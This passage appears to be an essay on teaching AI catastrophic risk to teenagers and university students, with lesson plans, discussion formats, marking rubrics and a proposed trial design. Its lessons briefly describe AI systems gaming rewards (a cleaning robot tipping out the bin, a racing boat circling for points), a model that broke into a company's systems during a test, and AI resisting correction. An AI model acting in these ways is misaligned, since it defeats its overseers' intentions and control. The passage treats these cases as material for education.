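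| Use documented incidents | Students found them motivating, but the choice of cases may have changed which values they thought urgent | AI teaching, 30 students |
| Acknowledge emotion and offer real forms of action | Pupils are more hopeful when teachers take their feelings seriously | Climate change, correlations only |
| Present careers without recruiting | A one-day workshop was followed by slightly more interest in AI careers | AI teaching, no comparison group |

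Sorting claims means listing each claim the course will make and marking it as settled or open. This can catch problems in good materials. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Educator guide AI safety*, written for teachers of 11- to 14-year-olds, includes a video with the message that AI models "do not think or have motives of their own". A course that covers future systems should mark the claim about motives as open, because AI professionals disagree about it.

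The best evidence from AI education for starting a course with how systems work comes from a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave some classes a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, 116 pupils from these and other classes solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts, half of which left out important information. Pupils who had taken the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other classes. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other classes. Some understanding of language models can therefore change how pupils use them, but the study doesn't show that pupils would reason better about catastrophe.

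Existing courses also teach the basics before the risks. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a University of Texas course that covers foundations in the first five lectures and dangers near the end. DebateUS's *Teaching AI* (2026), a high school curriculum of thirteen modules, leaves superintelligence until last. With this order, a teacher who falls behind will cut the lessons on risk, so a short course should spend only one lesson on the basics.

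Real action has a visible result. In a British project that Monroe and colleagues reviewed, pupils monitored energy use in their schools and cut electricity consumption by an average of 35%. *A Systematic Review of Climate Change Education* (2019) similarly argues for giving young people a "voice" and a "hand". In *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026), Pisan describes having students at the University of Washington Bothell write a "Student Bill of AI Rights" that governed their instructor's use of AI. One rule required the instructor to personally complete any AI-generated assignment before setting it. A school class could write similar rules for its teachers. Doing so would not make advanced AI safer, but pupils would see a powerful person accept limits they had proposed.

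Teaching about careers in AI risk needs care because many of the best materials come from organizations that recruit. In Jones (2024), *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, BlueDot says it wants more people to have the motivation to work on important problems. BlueDot considers it a failure when participants do not grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, and planned to change the course to correct this. A school can describe the same jobs without trying to motivate students to take them. It should include work in law, journalism and auditing as well as AI research, mention that some people doing this work think extinction is very unlikely, and leave out application links.

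### Structured discussion

Several of these choices depend on pupils being able to argue about an open question without turning it into a contest. One well-tested format is Structured Academic Controversy, which the psychologists David and Roger Johnson developed in the 1970s:

1. The teacher divides the class into groups of four and gives each pair one side of a policy question.
2. Each pair reads a short text and prepares reasons for its side.
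3. One pair presents for two minutes while the other takes notes, and then they swap roles.
4. The pairs change sides and add new reasons for the position they had opposed.
5. All four drop their assigned sides, say what they really think and look for points of agreement.

*Discussing Politics in Polarized Times* (McAvoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a 50-minute lesson in which pupils don't give their own opinions until the last ten minutes. McAvoy and colleagues also studied 281 students on a civics programme in Washington, D.C., who tried two other formats. The students' views were closer together after small groups looked for a policy on assault weapons that everyone could accept, and further apart after a team debate on carrying concealed guns. The topics differed, so the format may not explain the whole contrast, but the result is a reason to avoid declaring a winner in an AI risk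 course.

*Secondary Students and the Deliberation of Public Issues* (Avery, Levy and Simmons, 2014) compared classes that held three structured controversies over six months with similar classes that held none. Afterwards, students in both groups were asked for reasons for and against school uniforms, a topic the lessons had not covered. Those who had practised the format gave more reasons for the side they rejected. They did not feel better informed about the issues they had discussed, though that may be because they had learned how complicated those issues were.

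Students who practise arguing still need to be taught the facts. Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a German service that summarizes education research for teachers, describes a meta-analysis of computer-based group programmes with 1,235 students. The programmes improved students' arguing by 0.39 standard deviations and had no effect on their knowledge of the subject.

It may help students to practise arguing about a calmer topic first. In *Developing argumentation skills for democratic citizenship*, Iordanou, Fotiou and Zembylas had 112 sixth graders in Cyprus spend eight sessions arguing about either soft drinks or immigration to the United States. Both groups then wrote better essays on the fate of Turkish settlers in Cyprus, a painful subject for many of their families. However, the study had no untaught group for comparison, and all the students also spent a ninth session on the settlers.

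The last step of the format needs changing for AI. Opinions in Avery's deliberating classes converged, and Avery and colleagues could not tell whether students were persuaded or felt pressure to conform. Agreement is useful when a class is writing its own rules, but a class's agreement on a 10% chance of extinction is not evidence that the figure is right. For such estimates, groups should write down which facts or values they disagree about, and then each student can record an estimate in private.

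### A four-lesson unit for 15-year-olds

This unit fits into four 50-minute lessons in computing or citizenship.

| Question | Activity | Source | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How can a machine earn its reward without doing what people wanted? | A reward game, then the boat race | OpenAI's 2016 account of the boat race | Find a loophole in a new reward rule |
| 2. What has already gone wrong? | Sorting nine incident cards | Companies' incident reports and the AI Incident Database | Write one thing an incident proves and one it doesn't |
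| 3. How likely do experts think a catastrophe is? | Guessing, then reading a chart | The 2023 survey of AI researchers and the 2026 expert panel | A quiz on the spread of estimates |
| 4. Should companies need a licence to train the most powerful AI? | A structured controversy | One page of reasons for each side | Two good reasons for the side the pupil rejects |

In lesson 1, a pupil plays a cleaning robot that gets a point for every piece of paper it puts in the bin. The teacher has privately told this pupil to score as highly as possible and, if necessary, hints that the robot can tip the bin out and start again. The class then watches the boat circling for points. A Swiss experiment described by Monroe and colleagues supports this kind of plan. Pupils learned more from materials that started with their own ideas, broke a process into steps, kept only the key ideas and avoided technical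 terms.

The lesson ends with arithmetic from the DebateUS curriculum. If a system gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). For 200 steps, the chance is about 1 in 28,500. Pupils then look for the flaw in this calculation, which is that it leaves out error correction. A system that can notice and correct its mistakes will do much better. For the assessment, pupils read about a company that rewards a delivery robot for every parcel it marks as delivered. They describe how the robot could cheat and suggest a better rule.

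The nine cards in lesson 2 describe three cases of present harm, three of misuse and three in which a system did something its developers had not intended, so that no kind looks more important than the others. One card describes an AI model that broke into a real company's systems during a test. A student who answers well would say the case proves that a model can do this when testers connect it to the internet by mistake, but doesn't prove that future models will escape human control.

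Lesson 3 is the most likely to frighten pupils, so the teacher should hold it early in the week and say at the start that some people find the subject worrying. Pupils first write down an anonymous guess of the typical expert's estimate of the risk. They then see a chart with one dot per expert, work out the median and mean of ten sample estimates, and read a short argument for each of four of the estimates on the chart. The quiz asks for the median, how many experts in a hundred put the risk at 50% or more, and the best argument against the pupil's own view. Pupils can get full marks whether they put the risk at 1% or 60%.

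Lesson 4 uses the controversy format, which the class should already have tried on something like the school's phone rules. The licence is a better topic than extinction because it lends itself to arguments on both sides. In the last few minutes, the teacher explains what governments and researchers are doing, says which adult in school a worried pupil can talk to, and mentions that pupils may write to a politician for or against a licence.

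Teachers who want written assignments could adapt Michaelsen's *Lesson Plan*, which sets essays on existential risk and requires at least one counterargument. One essay topic is whether fear of AI escaping human control is justified or a barrier to innovation. The fear could be both, so a teacher should split that topic into two questions.

### A ten-week university seminar

University students have time to read the arguments in full. This seminar meets for two hours a week and needs no programming experience.

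| Week | Question | Reading or task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do language models learn? | Build a simple text predictor by hand from word counts |
| 2 | How do current systems fail? | Two incident reports |
| 3 | What do experts predict? | The 2023 survey, van Erven's criticism of it, and the 2026 expert panel |
| 4 | Why might AI cause a catastrophe? | Hendrycks's first chapter and extracts from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
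| 5 | Why might it not? | Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* |
| 6 | Where do the two cases disagree? | Break each case into steps and estimate them |
| 7 | How much could AI help an attacker? | The 2026 International AI Safety Report |
| 8 | What evidence would change the estimates? | Each student writes a list and defends it |
| 9 | Should governments pause advanced AI? | A structured controversy |
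| 10 | What does each student now think? | Presentations of the final essays |

Half the class, chosen at random, should do the week 5 reading before the week 4 reading. Otherwise every student would read the sceptics second, and the side they read last may have an advantage.

Week 6 is the centre of the course. Students split the case for loss of control into three questions, each of which assumes that the answer to the one before was yes:

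- Will people build AI that could overpower them by 2100?
- Will it resist correction?
- Will people fail to stop it?

Suppose Maya answers 80%, 20% and 25%, which multiply to 4%, and Tom answers 90%, 60% and 70%, which multiply to about 38%. They nearly agree on the first question, about the technology, but Tom's answers to the other two are each about three times Maya's, so they should spend their time discussing those two. Students should also discuss the method's weaknesses. It leaves out misuse, and anyone can make a disaster look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

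The final essay defends an estimate, and the marks are for reasoning:

| Criterion | Marks |
|---|---|
| States the opposing case in a way its supporters would accept | 30 |
| Uses evidence accurately and separates settled claims from open ones | 30 |
| Shows how the estimate follows from the steps | 25 |
| Says what evidence would change it, and by how much | 15 |
| Reaches a particular conclusion | 0 |

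Students with high and low estimates of AI risk could both get 100. At the end of term, the instructor should compare the two groups' average marks. A gap may not come from biased marking, because stronger students may happen to lean one way, but a large gap is a good reason to have a colleague with different views re-mark some essays.

Students can also estimate the probability that each of 20 events, such as the passage of a named bill, will happen by week 10. The usual score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Scores on 20 forecasts depend too much on luck to be used for a grade, but the exercise shows students what it feels like to be 90% sure and wrong.

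A seminar on AI risk may attract mostly worried students. *Depolarizing Through Deliberation in Civics Education* reports that organized discussion moderated the views of a mostly liberal group of high school students, so a like-minded group need not become more extreme. But moderate views are not necessarily more accurate, and inviting a well-informed sceptic would do more to improve the arguments.

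Instructors could also assign an online course on talking with people who hold different views. The Constructive Dialogue Institute tested its own course in a randomized trial with 775 college students and reported that 73% of those who completed it became less polarized. To judge that figure, an instructor would need to know what percentage of the control group became less polarized.

### Preparing teachers and informing parents

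Teachers in Avery's study attended three workshops during the year to learn the discussion format, practise it and reflect on it. The same pattern would suit the four-lesson unit. Before the first session, teachers would estimate what the median expert thinks and how widely experts differ, then see the survey results. They would also do the lessons as pupils. In the second session, they would practise answering hard questions, such as "Will I live to be thirty?" and "What do you think, miss?" The third would take place after everyone had taught the unit once.

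The Raspberry Pi Foundation designed its lessons for teachers with no technical background, and its guide includes advice on ground rules, tricky questions and "distancing techniques". One discussion question is about how "someone" would feel if they found themselves in an AI-generated image, so that no pupil has to describe a personal experience. The same wording works for fear, because "What might someone worry about after reading this?" is easier to answer in front of classmates than "Are you scared?"

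Many teachers also worry about parents. One teacher in McAvoy's study, with 18 years of experience, wondered whether a topic would be "too far for a parent". A short letter a week before the unit could prevent most misunderstandings:

> In the next four lessons your child will learn how AI systems can go wrong and why experts disagree about how dangerous future AI could be. We will show the full range of expert estimates and will not tell pupils which to believe or which policies to support. All the materials, and the names of the organizations that paid for them, are on the school website. Some pupils may find the third lesson worrying. Please contact us if you have questions or if your child has been anxious about this subject.

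The last sentence also gives the teacher useful information about which pupils to look out for.

### Keeping the materials current

AI lessons go out of date quickly. TOK Resource's *Existential Threats*, a lesson for the International Baccalaureate's Theory of Knowledge course, tells teachers that artificial general intelligence is "not on the horizon yet". Many people in the field would now disagree. The rules for Pisan's course did not mention AI tools in 2023, but by 2026 they required students to use them.

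The DebateUS curriculum has two ways of handling material that may go out of date. It attaches an "expiry note" to the statement that a language model just predicts the next word, and its module on artificial general intelligence deliberately leaves out specific forecasts and instead provides questions for judging them. A course that shows the range of expert views has to include forecasts, but it can keep them separate from the ideas they illustrate.

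| Lasting concept | Fact to check each term |
|---|---|
| A system can score well without doing what people wanted | The newest clear example |
| Small error rates add up over a long task | How long a task current systems can finish |
| Tests can miss failures | Which incidents companies have confirmed |
| A median hides the spread of estimates | The latest survey results and their date |
| Policy depends on values as well as facts | Which laws are in force |

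The slides would contain only lasting concepts. The facts would go on a single sheet, each with its source, the date someone last checked it and its expiry date. One teacher can update the sheet for a whole school, or one university for hundreds of schools. Teachers should leave out any fact that nobody has rechecked by its expiry date.

### The missing trial

The unit above rests mostly on evidence from other subjects, so researchers should test it before many schools adopt it. They could recruit schools with two classes taking the same subject under different teachers. In each school, they would toss a coin to decide which class takes the unit in the autumn. The other class would have its usual lessons and take the unit the following summer. Pupils would answer questions before the unit, a week after it and six months later.

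The trial needs four outcomes:

- Knowledge would include how AI systems learn, what the incidents established and how expert estimates vary. Researchers should use a test, because in Clerc's study pupils' own ratings did not reliably predict what they did with the chatbot.
- Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Pupils would say how confident they are in each test answer. A pupil who is 80% confident on average but gets 60% right is overconfident by 20 points.
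- Distress questions should ask about fear of AI catastrophe and, separately, about trouble sleeping or working. The researchers should decide in advance how large an increase would count against the unit, and make sure that the school can identify and help any pupil in serious difficulty.
- Group gaps would compare, for example, conservative and liberal pupils on knowledge and on how well they state the view they reject. Different estimates of the risk would not count as a gap.

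To calculate how many pupils such a trial needs, researchers first choose the smallest effect worth detecting. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, but a rise in distress of that size would matter if millions of pupils took the course. The number of pupils in each arm (those who take the unit and those who wait) is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

Here 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which is called its power.

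This would be enough if chance decided separately for each pupil. But classmates share a teacher and influence each other, so 25 pupils from one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. If the correlation within classes is 0.1, the researchers have to multiply the number of pupils by

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

That makes 1,333 pupils per arm, or about 54 classes. The whole trial would need 108 classes and 2,700 pupils. Researchers should recruit more classes than this, because some teachers will drop out. In the North Carolina climate trial, 5 of 26 did, and at that rate researchers would have to recruit about 67 classes per arm.

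A trial that tested only knowledge could be much smaller. To detect an effect of 0.5, which is below the average in the climate reviews, it would need 63 pupils per arm before the adjustment and about nine classes after it, by the same calculation. Such a trial could show that pupils learn from the unit but fail to detect a worrying increase in distress, so it should not be the only test before a national launch. With the same correlation and 80% power, the school trial planned in China could detect effects of about 0.25.

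A trial of an AI risk course should avoid the weaknesses of earlier studies. Clerc and colleagues assigned classes by timetable, so the classes may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. Researchers should schedule a second test day for absent pupils and analyse all pupils in the groups to which they were randomly assigned. If each pupil has a code and the school keeps the list of names, researchers can avoid the unmatched surveys that weakened the study by Bergh and colleagues. Someone other than the course's designers should run the trial and publish the analysis plan beforehand.

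### Leaving the subject out

Some teachers will say that schools should not teach about AI catastrophe at all. The timetable is full, the Irish climate programme made girls more anxious, and few teachers know the subject, so schools might teach it badly.

But pupils will hear about AI risk anyway. In the survey by Bergh and colleagues, 74% of pupils said they got information about AI from social media and only 36% from teachers. A pupil who has seen a video saying that everyone will be dead by 2030 is already frightened, and may never have heard that most experts think this very unlikely. This justifies a short, careful unit for teenagers, but not lessons for young children or a large share of the timetable. A school with no prepared teacher could reasonably teach only the first two lessons and answer questions about the rest. Nobody has shown that these four lessons would do pupils more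 good than four lessons on something else, though the trial could help to find out.

### Time for a trial

The trial would take one school year, but it need not delay the course much, because no education authority can train all its teachers at once. This matters because people who expect dangerous AI within a few years may object that schools can't wait for results. If there are places for 54 teachers in the autumn, drawing lots is a fair way to decide who goes first, and it creates a comparison group at almost no cost. The other classes wait about eight months. If the unit frightens pupils without teaching them much, schools will find out when only 54 classes have taken it, before it reaches 5,000.

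Urgency is also a weak reason to rush a course for 15-year-olds. If the danger is three years away, pupils who take the course now will only just be old enough to vote by then, and campaigners would do better to spend the time on adults who can already vote, write laws or run AI companies.
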